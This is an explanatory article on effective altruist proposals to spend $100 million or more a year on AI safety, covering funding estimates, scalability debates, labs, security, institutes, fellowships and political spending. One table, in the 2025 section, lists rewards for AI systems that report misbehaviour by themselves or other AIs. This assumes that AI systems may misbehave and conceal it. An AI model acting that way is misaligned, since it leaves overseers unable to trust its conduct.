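# Effective altruist proposals for very large AI safety projects

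## Why effective altruists looked for projects that could spend $100 million a year

Effective altruism is a movement whose members look for the ways to do the most good with given resources, then fund them or carry them out. They work on global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity's long-term future. Many of those who worry about the long-term future, often called longtermists, prioritize AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. In August 2021 some members began to ask for new projects that could each usefully spend $100 million or more a year. They called these "megaprojects", and many of the proposals concerned AI.

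Early effective altruists had little money and looked for small, very efficient charities, but by 2021 the movement had two fortunes behind it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna were giving theirs away through their foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had said he intended to donate most of his.

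### The money available in 2021

In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, who then ran the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, published *Is effective altruism growing?*, which estimated how much donors had committed. His figures were guesses, many of them off the top of his head, and he asked readers to treat them like notes from a podcast.

| Donors | Committed, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's estimated $25 billion |
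| FTX founders | 16.5 | Mostly Bankman-Fried's stake, after a funding round in July 2021 |
| Other donors to charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends | 3.3 | $100 million a year at a 4% discount rate |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Guess |
| Founders Pledge, a pledge for entrepreneurs | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can, a pledge to donate part of one's income | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, less 80% for people who drop out |
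| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| Total | 46.1 | Could "easily be off by $10 billion" |

The GiveWell row contains a mistake. A permanent $100 million a year at 4 percent is worth $2.5 billion, and correcting this would lower the total to $45.3 billion. That change is small compared with Todd's own margin of error. The concentration of the money mattered more, since two sources supplied about 85 percent of it. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80 percent of its value. The total kept rising at first, to about $50 billion in mid-2022 according to a later forum analysis, *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*. Then FTX failed, and Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's fortune was almost entirely gone by November 2022.

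Todd estimated that effective altruists were spending about $420 million a year, only about 0.9 percent of the $46 billion committed. Roughly 60 percent of the spending went through Open Philanthropy, which had deliberately held its grants level since 2017 while it built up staff. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median answer was that donors should give 3 percent a year, which would be about $1.4 billion of that sum. Moskovitz and Tuna also wanted to give everything away within their lifetimes, which Todd thought would require giving about $1 billion a year fairly soon.

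Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang", meaning money that donors have already committed beyond what existing projects can use well. He illustrated it with numbers he described as semi-made-up. Suppose that in 2015 the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people, and that its donors employed 30 percent of them at a cost of $100,000 each per year, or $75 million in total. A fund that pays out 2 percent a year can keep going indefinitely, so $10 billion yields $200 million a year, leaving a surplus of $125 million. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, salaries come to $225 million, income to $1 billion, and the surplus to $775 million. On those numbers, the surplus could have paid 7,750 more people, which is more than the 7,400 active members Todd counted. Spending it would have taken nearly eighty new organisations of the usual size, at $10 million a year each, or about eight at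 $100 million.

A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Is effective altruism growing?* asked Todd why the movement didn't simply pay people more. Todd answered that doubling salaries might enlarge the pool of talent by 10 percent, so the extra money would do about a tenth as much good per dollar as existing spending. He also feared bad publicity. Others in the thread found this too pessimistic. One replied that if the movement's members really cared so little about pay, they would donate most of any raise, so the money would not be lost.

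Todd saw the surplus mainly in work on the long-term future and in building the movement itself, and much less clearly in global health, where charities could already absorb large sums. He noted that AI safety, unlike biosecurity, had no existing profession for donors to hire from, so money had taken longer to turn into work there. He did not think unspent money was wasted, because donors could invest it or pay people outside the movement, but he thought some especially good opportunities were lost because nobody was available to take them.

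Todd soon regretted the word "overhang". In an October 2021 talk, published by 80,000 Hours as *The growth of effective altruism*, he said that it made grants sound easy to get, when funders turned down anything below a high standard. In *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, Todd (2022) proposed talking about a funding bar that rises and falls instead.

### Todd's call and the meaning of "megaproject"

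In the comments on his July estimate, Todd had written that he was keener to find people who could run "$100m+ per year 'megaprojects'" than to find more non-profits spending $1 million to $10 million. He took the idea to Twitter on 5 August. In *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, Todd (2021) wrote that most projects in the movement could use up to about $10 million a year well, and that the growing surplus meant it needed some that could use about $100 million. According to a machine-written abstract of the thread, he argued that three megaprojects would do more good than ten medium-sized projects even if they were a third less cost-effective. If each project spends its full budget, the three megaprojects do as much good as $200 million spent at the ordinary rate, compared with $100 million for the ten medium-sized ones. He also pointed out that the movement's largest organisations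 from before 2015 were still among its largest. He thought the movement most lacked people to lead big projects, followed by more and better ideas.

The next day Nathan Young asked on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, what projects could grow to that size. More than 170 comments followed. People suggested replacing the MacArthur Foundation's funding for nuclear policy, buying media companies, building underground refuges and tracking new pathogens. They also suggested institutes, prizes and secure computing for AI safety.

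The EA Forum wiki entry *Megaprojects* defines the term as "projects that could deploy $100 million or more in funding per year". In his October talk, Todd adds that a project must be able to spend the money cost-effectively. Young used the term for any project that could eventually grow to $100 million, including very small ones that would have to succeed several times over to get there.

Scholars of construction and engineering use the same word for a single project that costs $1 billion or more. The two thresholds lie closer together than they look. To compare a yearly sum with a one-off cost, economists discount future payments, because money later is worth less than money now. A payment that continues for ever is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate:

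present value = $100 million ÷ 0.08 = $1.25 billion.

A forum user gave this figure in reply to someone who had called the two meanings quite different. It depends on the discount rate and on how long the project lasts. At the 4 percent rate that Todd used for GiveWell's donors, spending $100 million a year forever has a present value of $2.5 billion. At 8 percent, the same annual spending on a project that closed after ten years has a present value of about $670 million. Under Todd's 2 percent payout rule, a donor would need to set aside $5 billion to support one megaproject permanently.

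### Total impact and cost-effectiveness

Effective altruists were used to asking how much good a dollar does and counting a large budget as a cost, so the search for expensive projects sat awkwardly with their habits. In the forum post *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, MichaelA (2022) agreed that nobody should value the capacity to absorb money for its own sake, because the aim is the greatest total good. He argued that efficiency had been a useful proxy for that aim while money was short, but was becoming less useful. He considered small efforts with huge effects, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, better than megaprojects. But he argued that many things worth doing are expensive, that the movement had neglected them out of habit, and that people who run one large project learn skills they can use on the next.

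One commenter thought this was overcomplicated. He wrote that impact equals cost-effectiveness times cost, so doubling either one doubles the impact. MichaelA disagreed because doubling the budget also uses twice the resources. He would rather make 80,000 Hours' existing staff twice as effective than make the organization twice as large, because the extra people could then work elsewhere.

Peter Wildeford, of the research group Rethink Priorities, illustrated the argument with numbers in a comment that he later expanded. *In current EA, scalability matters* (Wildeford, 2022) describes an imaginary world with four ways to buy "units of impact". Donors can buy each of three projects only once, but they can buy unlimited cash transfers, which he modelled on the charity GiveDirectly.

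| Project | Cost | Units of impact | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 |
| Beta | $100 million | 200,000 | $500 |
| Gamma | $1 billion | 300,000 | $3,333 |
| Cash transfers | Any amount | 1 for each $2,000 | $2,000 |

Suppose donors have $2 billion and can also spend $200,000 of it on research that finds another project just like Alpha or Beta. They fund Alpha and Beta, the research, and the project it finds, then put the rest into cash transfers. Should the researchers look for a second Alpha or a second Beta?

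| | Second Alpha | Second Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Units from the original Alpha and Beta ($100.1 million) | 201,000 | 201,000 |
| Units from the new project | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Money left for cash transfers | $1,899.6 million | $1,799.7 million |
| Units from cash transfers | 949,800 | 899,850 |
| Total units | 1,151,800 | 1,300,850 |

Wildeford gave 1,350,350 units for the second Beta, which is off by 49,500 because of an arithmetic error. The conclusion still holds after the correction, because the second Beta adds 149,050 more units than the second Alpha, although each of its units costs five times as much. The argument does not extend to Gamma, the largest project. Its $1 billion would buy 300,000 units, while the same money in cash transfers would buy 500,000, so no sensible donor would fund it.

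A reply to Wildeford explained the result in a way that makes "scale" less mysterious. A new project is worth the amount by which it beats the bar, multiplied by the money it can take:

value added = (units per dollar − units per dollar at the bar) × room for funding.

The bar here is the 0.0005 units per dollar that cash transfers deliver. Alpha delivers 0.01 units per dollar, so it adds 0.0095 × $100,000 = 950 units. Beta delivers 0.002, so it adds 0.0015 × $100 million = 150,000. Either way, the research forgoes another 100 units, because its $200,000 could have gone to cash transfers. By this account, size mattered no more in 2022 than in 2012. The only change was that the bar had fallen, so some large projects that once fell short now cleared it.

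The same commenter pointed out that the example forces a choice that real donors may not face. If research can continue, the commenter argued, donors should find both the second Alpha and the second Beta, for 1,301,700 units in all. That is right as far as money goes, but it would take 177 successful searches for new Alphas to match a single new Beta. Each search needs researchers, someone to assess the grant and someone to run the project, and Todd thought the movement was short of such people. The case for large projects therefore depends on this shortage at least as much as on the amount of money available.

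It also depends on knowing how cost-effective a grant must be to be worth making. Donors had a fair idea of this in global health, where, Wildeford noted, GiveWell was looking for charities at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers and had found room for only about $400 million of such giving. Work on the long-term future had no agreed threshold. A donor there needs a last-dollar benchmark, the value of the least good grant the donor expects to make, because a new project takes money from that grant. In a forum discussion of large charities in August 2021, one participant complained that nobody could tell whether a project worth expanding had to look like a good climate charity or like a serious contender for the most important work in AI alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Todd agreed that the benchmark should be Open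 Philanthropy's last dollar in that area, with allowance for investment returns in the meantime, but called it extremely uncertain. He suggested carbon offsets as a minimum that he hoped donors could beat by a wide margin. Donors could therefore estimate the room for funding in an AI safety megaproject but could only guess at the other terms in the formula.

### Whether large projects fail more often

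Ozzie Gooen, a member of the movement who builds forecasting tools, objected to the word "megaproject". He wrote under Young's question that megaprojects are "notoriously problematic" because they seem to fail more often than other projects and to cost far more than their planners predict. A field of research studies why, and he linked to work on the causes from University College London. Silicon Valley, by contrast, starts many small companies and helps the successful ones grow quickly. He thought a funder should build something huge from nothing only when there is no other option.

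Others doubted that the evidence applied to the organisations Todd had in mind. One user replied that the research deals mostly with dams, bridges and other infrastructure. Others could use the word "megaproject" in a different sense from Bent Flyvbjerg, a leading scholar of such projects. Gooen thought that huge software projects and government schemes go wrong in the same way as infrastructure when they involve many parties and cannot develop in small steps. He cited One Laptop per Child, which set out to supply cheap computers to schoolchildren in poor countries. He added that bridges might even be easier, because engineers have long experience of building them.

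The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Gooen said he worried less about the difference between $100 million and $1 billion than about unfamiliar kinds of projects that must spend a large sum quickly on plans nobody can change. He suggested the wording about projects that could grow, and Young added it to his question. Someone who had proposed underground shelters conceded that the objection applied to that idea, since a shelter for more than a hundred people, stocked for thirty years, is difficult to build whoever pays for it.

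Neither party produced figures for research organisations, so the failure rate of dams is weak evidence about them. Gooen's narrower point is stronger. A laboratory that hires ten people a year can stop when the work goes badly, whereas a half-dug shelter is worth very little. However, one commenter argued that some organisations need a large budget to attract their founders at all, citing the AI company OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Another found that the think tank's main grant was $11 million a year for five years, so it had recruited a prominent founder on about a tenth of a megaproject's budget.

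### Whether research charities can grow that large

The day after Young's question, the forum user Kirsten (2021) raised a more practical difficulty in *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, asking what a charity whose staff all work at desks would spend $100 million on. If half the budget goes on staff, and each costs $200,000 with benefits and taxes, the charity needs 250 people. GiveWell, one of the movement's largest organisations, spent about $6 million in 2020, excluding money it passed on to other charities, so it would have to grow roughly seventeenfold. By contrast, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, spent $65 million that year. Yet 8 of the 13 charities launched by the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship did only research or advocacy. Kirsten concluded that people who wanted to spend large sums well should look to physical things, such as vaccines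 or systems for detecting new diseases, and learn to negotiate contracts and manage supply chains.

This is wrong as a general rule about desk work, and the replies gave counterexamples. Nineteen American universities each spent more than $1 billion a year on research. RTI, a non-profit research institute, had a budget of nearly $1 billion. The Gates Foundation spent about $240 million on management and general expenses alone. Kirsten accepted RTI and the Gates Foundation as counterexamples, but not Bell Labs, AT&T's former research arm, because she thought it had spent much of its money on equipment.

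The objection is stronger as a claim about speed. One participant observed that effective altruist organisations often wanted staff who already knew the movement's ideas in detail, and that few such people existed. A university, by contrast, can hire any good chemist. The reply was that as a field matures, researchers break its problems into better-defined pieces that outsiders can take on. That may well happen, but it takes years, and Todd wanted the projects soon. A commenter also raised the worry that a research organisation of this size fills up with work of little value, but did not believe it, because large institutions produce much of the world's scientific progress.

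Todd accepted much of Kirsten's case but concluded instead that founders should try to maximise cost-effectiveness multiplied by scale. He wrote that research and advocacy groups can often be ten times as cost-effective as big physical projects, so a research group spending $10 million a year might do as much good as a physical project spending $100 million. By that measure, some of the best answers to Young's question would never have become megaprojects.

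AI research was unusual because it could spend a lot of money without a large staff. Commenters pointed to Anthropic, a new AI company that had just raised $124 million, and noted that work on large models requires a lot of computing power. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in its 2017 tax year, about a quarter of its expenses. A safety laboratory that trained or studied large models could spend $100 million a year with far fewer than 250 people.

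## Laboratories, institutes and other organisations proposed for AI safety

Most of the AI proposals under Nathan Young's question were only a few lines long, and few gave a cost. Commenters wanted to buy computing power, better security, places for researchers to work, and influence over AI companies. Longer proposals over the next five years included many of the same ideas, with larger sums.

### Laboratories and stakes in AI companies

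One commenter proposed a megaproject on "aligning narrow superhuman models". Its researchers would take a model that knows more than they do about some subject, such as medicine, and look for ways to make it use that knowledge as they intend. They could fine-tune, or adjust, models that others have trained, but the project would use far more money if they also trained large models themselves. Controlling the whole of training would let them change one part of it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic already seemed to be planning this.

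Such a laboratory might not stay focused on safety. In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that alignment research brings an AI company costs and no immediate return, so an alignment organisation that wants to grow has to move into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. A donor could remove that pressure by covering the laboratory's costs, but those costs rise fast. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the notes for a talk by Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, cites an estimate that the cost of the largest training runs grows two- to fivefold each year. Even if it only doubles, a laboratory that spends $100 million on a run in its first year must spend $1.6 billion in its fifth to keep pace.

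Another of Young's commenters included AI safety in a list of megaprojects but noted that the movement was already working on it, so the main organisations might have no room for more money. Someone replied that Redwood Research, a new alignment laboratory, probably had the most room, because it seemed the most interested in growing. They added that if the existing groups could not use more money, donors should find other ways to expand the field, which was tiny compared with capabilities research.

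One commenter suggested buying shares in AI companies, which would need hardly any staff. The commenter thought donors could invest very large sums, influence the companies' decisions and perhaps make a profit, but did not say how large a holding they would need for real influence. *EA megaprojects continued*, by Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues, proposed in late 2021 buying whole machine-learning companies. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million in 2014 and could still influence its important decisions, although DeepMind kept considerable freedom. Other companies might accept a similar deal with an owner who wanted them to work on safe AI, and might then be more willing to cooperate if laboratories began to race each other. Owning such a company would cost more than the DeepMind price suggests, because the owner must also pay for research every year or let the company fund it by selling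 AI products.

Someone also wondered about buying up AI chips and leaving them idle. The reply was that manufacturers would make more.

### Information security

One of Young's commenters wanted to spend $100 million a year to hire about ten world-class security experts and give them whatever they needed to protect Anthropic and other organisations with potentially dangerous technical knowledge. People at such organisations had told the commenter that their security was unacceptably weak, that they were probably too obscure for anyone to attack, or that they were trying to hire someone but couldn't find anyone good. The last answer suggests that these organisations lacked specialists more than money.

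A supporter wanted to design a secure computer system, from the processor up to the applications, and publish the designs. The estimate included thirty senior designers of hardware, operating systems and compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) at $500,000 a year each, and fifty other staff at $300,000 each. At this total of $30 million a year, $100 million would last a little over three years and would cover design but not manufacture. The supporter later guessed that the work might take tens of millions of dollars a year for perhaps a decade.

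Others doubted that this would fix the weakest point. They argued that a secure operating system achieves little if people run insecure programs on it, and that ordinary measures, such as monitoring networks and teaching staff to spot fraudulent emails, might help more. The supporter answered that attackers would then target the chips and the operating system, so every layer had to be secure. A sceptic pointed out that large companies would save millions a year with such a system, yet none seemed to have one. Another participant said everyone they knew in the profession thought no feasible spending would stop a determined attack by the United States, Russia, China or Israel. If so, the money would protect a laboratory from criminals and weaker states, but perhaps not from the governments most interested in its models.

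### Institutes, a university and a think tank

Grimm and colleagues suggested setting up three to five research institutes, modelled on those of Germany's Max Planck Society, to work on AI safety, biosecurity, global health and effective altruism's other causes. The institutes would cost roughly €90 million to €150 million a year. In 2019 the society ran 86 institutes on €2.5 billion, or about €30 million each. Its researchers have no teaching duties and can hold grants for as long as ten years. If each cause had one institute, AI safety would receive about €30 million a year, or about a third of a megaproject.

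They also took up a suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, for a university. It would offer general degrees covering all the movement's causes and specialised degrees in subjects such as AI alignment. It would pay staff more than other universities do, and let some concentrate on research and others on teaching. They did not estimate the cost.

One reader saw little advantage over institutes at ordinary universities, and feared that the movement would grow more slowly if its members spent less time among outsiders. Another would rather fund a department of AI safety at an existing university, because its staff and graduates would share the university's prestige. A university seemed likely to agree to this, since the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute were both at Oxford. A commenter under Young's question had made much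 the same proposal. The reply was that a department is also subject to its university's administration, which is often poor, and to promotion rules that reward publications. Those rules put researchers at a disadvantage if their results are too sensitive to publish.

Prestige may also matter less than access to the leading models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a shift in safety research from universities to AI companies. Less than a decade ago, a few graphics processors were enough to train a language model, so an academic group could compete. A new department would now need a large computing budget, or a company's cooperation, to study the most capable systems.

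A commenter announced that a group including former private-equity partners had been working with major donors on a university and would launch it fairly soon. A grantmaker at EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, wrote to them but got no reply. The grantmaker found that other grantmakers did not seem to know them either. EA Funds offered $30,000 to $500,000 for a good pilot of any idea on the list.

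Grimm and colleagues proposed a policy think tank on the scale of the Brookings Institution, which spent over $90 million a year, or the RAND Corporation, which spent about $340 million. Its staff would research important policy questions and follow legislation in major countries, and a network of lobbyists could press governments to act. Even the Brookings figure is eight times the $11 million a year that launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They warned that the hardest part might be finding trusted senior people rather than money.

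### A budget for $1 billion

A LessWrong user asked how to spend $1 billion on AI safety from start to finish. One answer gave a ten-year budget with an amount for almost every item.

| Item | Cost per year, $ million | Over ten years, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to existing organisations | 2 | 20 |
| A new alignment research organisation of up to about 50 people | 5 | 50 |
| Preparing to use large amounts of computing power | 0.4 | 4 |
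| Reserve for computing power | | 100–200 |
| An organisation to look for further opportunities | 3 | 30 |
| Reserve for the opportunities it finds | 30 | 300 |
| Courses, textbooks and grants for students | 6 | 60 |
| Total | | 564–664 |

The writer also wanted to pay experts in neighbouring fields to move into alignment, but gave no separate amount for this. Over 70 percent of the total is reserved for computing power that might suddenly become important or for projects nobody had yet thought of. The definite plans come to $164 million, or about $16 million a year. Existing organisations receive little because they would only have to pass on any money beyond what they need.

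The writer thought the remaining 40 percent or so of the billion might have to go to a large hierarchical non-profit that would turn ordinary philosophers, mathematicians and software engineers into alignment researchers. Bad ideas might become popular there, so someone would need tight control of the money. The biggest problem was the donor's taste, because people skilled at collecting grants can market useless projects to a donor who can't judge the work. The writer advised a billionaire without that expertise to do something like what Open Philanthropy was doing.

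*How to turn money into AI safety?*, a LessWrong post on the same problem, was more hopeful about existing organisations, which its writer didn't think were near their limits. But each new recruit needs supervision from someone the organisation already trusts, and new groups usually need founders who built their reputations in older ones. Donors who want large organisations later must therefore get existing ones to start expanding now.

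A commenter replied that alignment was harder to expand than most fields because nobody understood the problem well enough to divide it among a large staff, or even to write a textbook. Another argued that if nobody knows the right approach, many people should try different ones at once, which requires neither a textbook nor a supervisor. The first agreed for small amounts of funding, but thought that large amounts would reward whoever looked good to funders. The second answered that scarce funding might be worse, since applicants learn from every rejection to imitate what funders like.

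### Plans on the scale of a government

In 2023 Nicholas Kross complained on LessWrong that people were not even trying to think of alignment megaprojects. Kross believed that most researchers who were concerned about the risk of extinction considered talent scarcer than money. But Kross argued that if very few people can contribute usefully, the field should spend much more on finding and training them, as the American government did with mathematicians and physicists in the twentieth century.

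Kross then listed what an organisation with the US government's money and power could do:

- pay a lasting basic income to everyone who works only on alignment
- move all alignment researchers to one place with free housing, possibly by force
- run a school system or a network of universities devoted to alignment and rational thinking
- train people from a young age, or use genetic engineering to produce more talent
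- enforce a worldwide halt to large training runs.

The list gave no costs. Kross knew that no existing alignment fund could pay for it, but thought donors could try smaller versions of some items.

Several participants objected to central control. One said that a single missile could destroy a field that had gathered in one place, and that government or military managers would be bad at exploring unusual ideas. This participant preferred many short collaborations, each between a few people. Another doubted that any government could recreate the culture of the San Francisco Bay Area from the top down. He also thought Kross put too much weight on geniuses, since about 130,000 other people had worked on the Manhattan Project. He considered government money plentiful but hard to obtain, and suggested building on universities and voluntary training programmes for young researchers. A critic of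 the basic income asked how anyone would tell real researchers from frauds and whether it would cover equipment and assistants, problems that ordinary research grants already dealt with.

People who replied also disagreed about whether money was short. One said that grantmakers believed they lacked projects worth funding. Another, who had grant applications pending, said the field was clearly short of funds, especially since the collapse of FTX. He knew researchers who had turned down prestigious careers to work on alignment and then waited for money that funders had promised them, and others who lent colleagues cash in the meantime. Both could be right. Grantmakers may see few good proposals while the researchers they have already chosen wait to be paid, and insecure contracts drive away the experienced people the field most needs.

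### Larger sums in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, donors expected shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI to give billions of dollars. In a written version of Chen's talk, Manifund estimated that year's spending at $100–500 billion on advanced AI and $100–500 million on AI safety, about a thousandth as much. Spending on climate change was around $10 billion a year. Chen expected safety spending to grow faster than AI spending, but did not think billions could be spent through grants alone.

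In *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money to improve AI safety* (2025), the pseudonymous writer GradientDissenter listed things that such sums could buy.

| Proposal | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries to attract about 250 people from AI companies | $7 billion a year |
| Three protective masks for everyone in the United States, in case AI helps someone make a biological weapon | $3 billion once |
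| Campaigns to raise public awareness | Up to $500 million a year |
| Computing power for safety researchers | $100 million a year |
| American residence permits for 100 foreign researchers | $100 million once |
| Rewards for AI systems that report misbehaviour by themselves or others | Almost unlimited |
| Computing power for AI systems that do safety research | Almost unlimited in future |
| Payments to AI companies for cheap safety measures, such as guarding data centres | No figure |

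Safety researchers outside the AI companies told GradientDissenter that they were not very short of computing power, while those inside said they benefited a lot from having plenty of it. GradientDissenter suspected that the outside researchers had not imagined what they could do with more.

The most open-ended research item was computing power for AI systems that would do the safety research. GradientDissenter thought in 2025 that AI could not yet automate this research, but that donors might later be able to spend almost unlimited sums on it. Another forum writer also expected AI labour to absorb very large sums, but was not sure that donors could spend even $10 billion on it well. AI labour would remove the shortage of researchers that limited the 2021 proposals, though someone would still have to judge the results.

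GradientDissenter called the list "just a floor" and thought much better opportunities were available at the time. If money arrived gradually, safety organisations could grow into major research institutions and put the money to better use than anything in the table.

In *sixteen schemes for ai safety* (June 2026), Chen returned to the idea of a university and also proposed a research journal and an academic conference. He warned that some of his ideas were "completely harebrained" and declined to say which. Many of his other schemes dealt with hiring, which he considered the biggest problem for most safety organisations. In one, a single service would interview each candidate once and send the results to every employer. If 500 people each applied to 20 organisations, separate interviewing would take 10,000 interviews, while a shared service would need 500, plus the work of dealing with 20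 employers. The service would cost far less than a laboratory, but might help laboratories find the staff to grow.

### Media and political spending

Sophie Kim, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2026 essay that AI safety research could not absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people worked on AI risk. She also thought research would achieve little without legislation, since companies could ignore any safety method that slowed them down. She wanted to put billions into media and politics, where she said experienced professionals already knew how to spend the money. Kim wrote the essay for a contest run by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which asked, among other things, what the OpenAI Foundation should do with its money. Patel gave first place to a proposal to spend tens of billions on ending disease (*blog prize winners*).

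Kim cited a 2026 poll in which American voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues, with 24 percent compared with 84 percent for the cost of living. The documentary *The AI Doc* had sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States, while *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix. She proposed national advertising, films for streaming services, and coalitions with parents, workers and privacy campaigners. One of Young's commenters had suggested in 2021 hiring five film studios to make realistic films about AI disasters, but Kim made films central to her proposal.

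Kim compared the $105 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. An industry-backed campaign committee had another $125 million for elections, and Meta was spending $65 million on state candidates. The safety side was badly outspent, but these figures don't show that it could use billions. Matching the industry's combined $295 million would take about three megaprojects' annual budgets. GradientDissenter had suggested a limit of $500 million a year for public awareness, fearing that a campaign as large as Coca-Cola's would backfire. A reader of Kim's essay who admired the plan suggested that she first ask for $1 million to run trials, then return in six months with a plan for $100 million.

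Kim's case against research was also too strong. She herself quoted a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving whose team had roughly tripled its AI safety grants in a year while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. Another forum writer put the yearly spending of AI safety non-profits at about $1 billion and guessed that doubling it would roughly halve the value of the last dollar. By these figures, research could use considerably more money, though less productively, and perhaps not tens of billions. Kim did not want to abandon research, and wrote elsewhere that alignment research was worth pursuing even if nobody could be sure it would succeed.

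In another post, *stop donating to ai safety research*, Kim set out what the choice would cost an individual American donor. Gifts to research charities are tax-deductible, but the law restricts how much those charities can lobby. Other non-profits can lobby without limit, but donors get no deduction. A donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a research charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. If the donor gave that $658,750 to a lobbying group instead, the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. Kim thought the lobbying group would do so, because large foundations rarely fund such groups.

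Kim found only three policy grants among 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A reader named several more, each above $1 million. Kim admitted that her search had been crude, but believed that all of them had gone to charities with limits on lobbying. Another reader said that charities doing advocacy were short of money too. Michael Dickens's review of 77 organisations, commissioned by Rethink Priorities, similarly found that the field neglected policy advocacy and communication.

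In July 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht welcomed political spending in *The Flood* but thought concentrating it would provoke opponents. Rival committees had spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, a candidate who supported AI safety, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leicht wrote that $19 million in support of Bores did not stop the early favourite from winning, and that such fights were scaring other politicians away from AI safety. Opponents can also undo a conspicuous campaign for a fraction of its cost. Leicht wanted many separate groups with different political outlooks, each able to talk to politicians the others could not reach.

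Leicht took seriously the argument that a single campaign lets donors put everything behind the strategy most likely to win, but thought that further money achieved little once a politician had a message that worked and a reason to keep to it. New groups would also need senior people with good reputations in Washington, a record of earlier spending and time to test their messages. Kim had assumed that political organisations could start using billions immediately, but they too would have to find trusted senior people, whom Grimm and colleagues had thought a large think tank would lack.

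## Very high salaries and very large prizes for outside researchers

Most of these organisations would have hired from the small pool of people who already worked on AI safety or wanted to. Other proposals were to pay outsiders, such as famous mathematicians. A donor can pay them a salary whatever they achieve, or a prize only if they find a solution. A donor who pays salaries has to choose the right people in advance, and loses the money if they fail. With a prize, the researchers bear that risk, but the donor must define a solution beforehand, or at least recognise one afterwards.

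### A fellowship at $5 million a year

Greg Colbourn's *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023) set out a detailed plan for buying time. He drafted it between November 2021 and November 2022 and was about to publish it when FTX failed. Talking about spending so much then seemed inappropriate, so he waited until March 2023.

Colbourn wanted to pay people such as the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao or the champion programmer Gennady Korotkevich about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Contracts could be as short as three months, and payments could be as high as $1 billion. A panel of leading alignment researchers would choose a "dream team" of people unlikely to work on the problem otherwise, and only the people chosen would get an offer.

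The fellows would begin with a two-week retreat, to which they could bring their families. They would spend one week reading and the other talking to alignment researchers. Those who liked the subject would then go on sabbatical from their jobs and work mostly from home. To keep employers happy, a donor who gave Tao $10 million might also give his university $5 million. Fellows would report to the panel in confidence and would not have to publish, since their results might help people build dangerous systems.

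Colbourn thought the outside researchers would need little training, because the field was young and he mainly wanted fresh ideas from them. He also saw little point in supervising people cleverer than their supervisors. He thought a lone genius could do more for alignment than for climate change, where someone who discovered a new source of energy would still need many others to build it.

One objection is that such people don't care much about money. Colbourn answered that they could spend it on things they do care about, such as scholarships or a mathematics institute of their own. He pointed out that the Chinese company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists, and that the mathematician Jim Simons had staffed his hedge fund, Renaissance Technologies, with the equivalent of a top university department. However, Huawei's recruits kept working on subjects close to their earlier research,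 so they are evidence that money can persuade mathematicians to change employers, which is easier than persuading them to change subjects.

He therefore wanted prestige as well as money, and hoped that universities such as Oxford or Berkeley would lend their names. A cryptocurrency millionaire acting alone might look like a crackpot and damage the whole field's reputation.

Colbourn worried that the scheme could speed up capabilities research. Fellows might develop a taste for wealth and decide to get more of it by building powerful AI, or conclude that the risk was small. He thought OpenAI had already set a precedent, and wrote that this "could be a defeater" for the idea. As a safeguard, he suggested asking candidates for a rough research plan, which someone would have to judge, and continuing only with those who were tackling a central part of the problem.

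### Whether anyone could judge the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that you cannot pay $5 million each to "legible geniuses from other fields" and expect great alignment work. He gave several reasons:

- They made their names in fields where people soon find out whether a result is right, and may do worse where nothing corrects them.
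- They chose fields in which others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere.
- Alignment requires an unusual ability to notice fatal difficulties without help. It is rare, so any particular genius probably lacks it.
- Newcomers do not know where the real difficulties are and cannot tell good work from bad.
- Funders cannot tell either, unless Yudkowsky checks everything for them, and he did not have the stamina.

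The first three reasons lower the chance that any one fellow succeeds, but a donor who expects most grants to fail could accept that. Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people who were interested and had done the reading were better bets than a random person, especially if they were in their twenties. This counts somewhat against prizewinners, who tend to be older. Colbourn had noticed this problem and suggested approaching the prizewinners' graduate students too.

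The difficulty of judging the work is more serious. Colbourn replied that Yudkowsky might be right, but that somebody should find out by trying, and he was willing to contribute a significant part of his own wealth. A trial would show whether famous people accept such offers, but not whether they do good alignment work unless somebody could judge that work, and Yudkowsky denied that anyone could.

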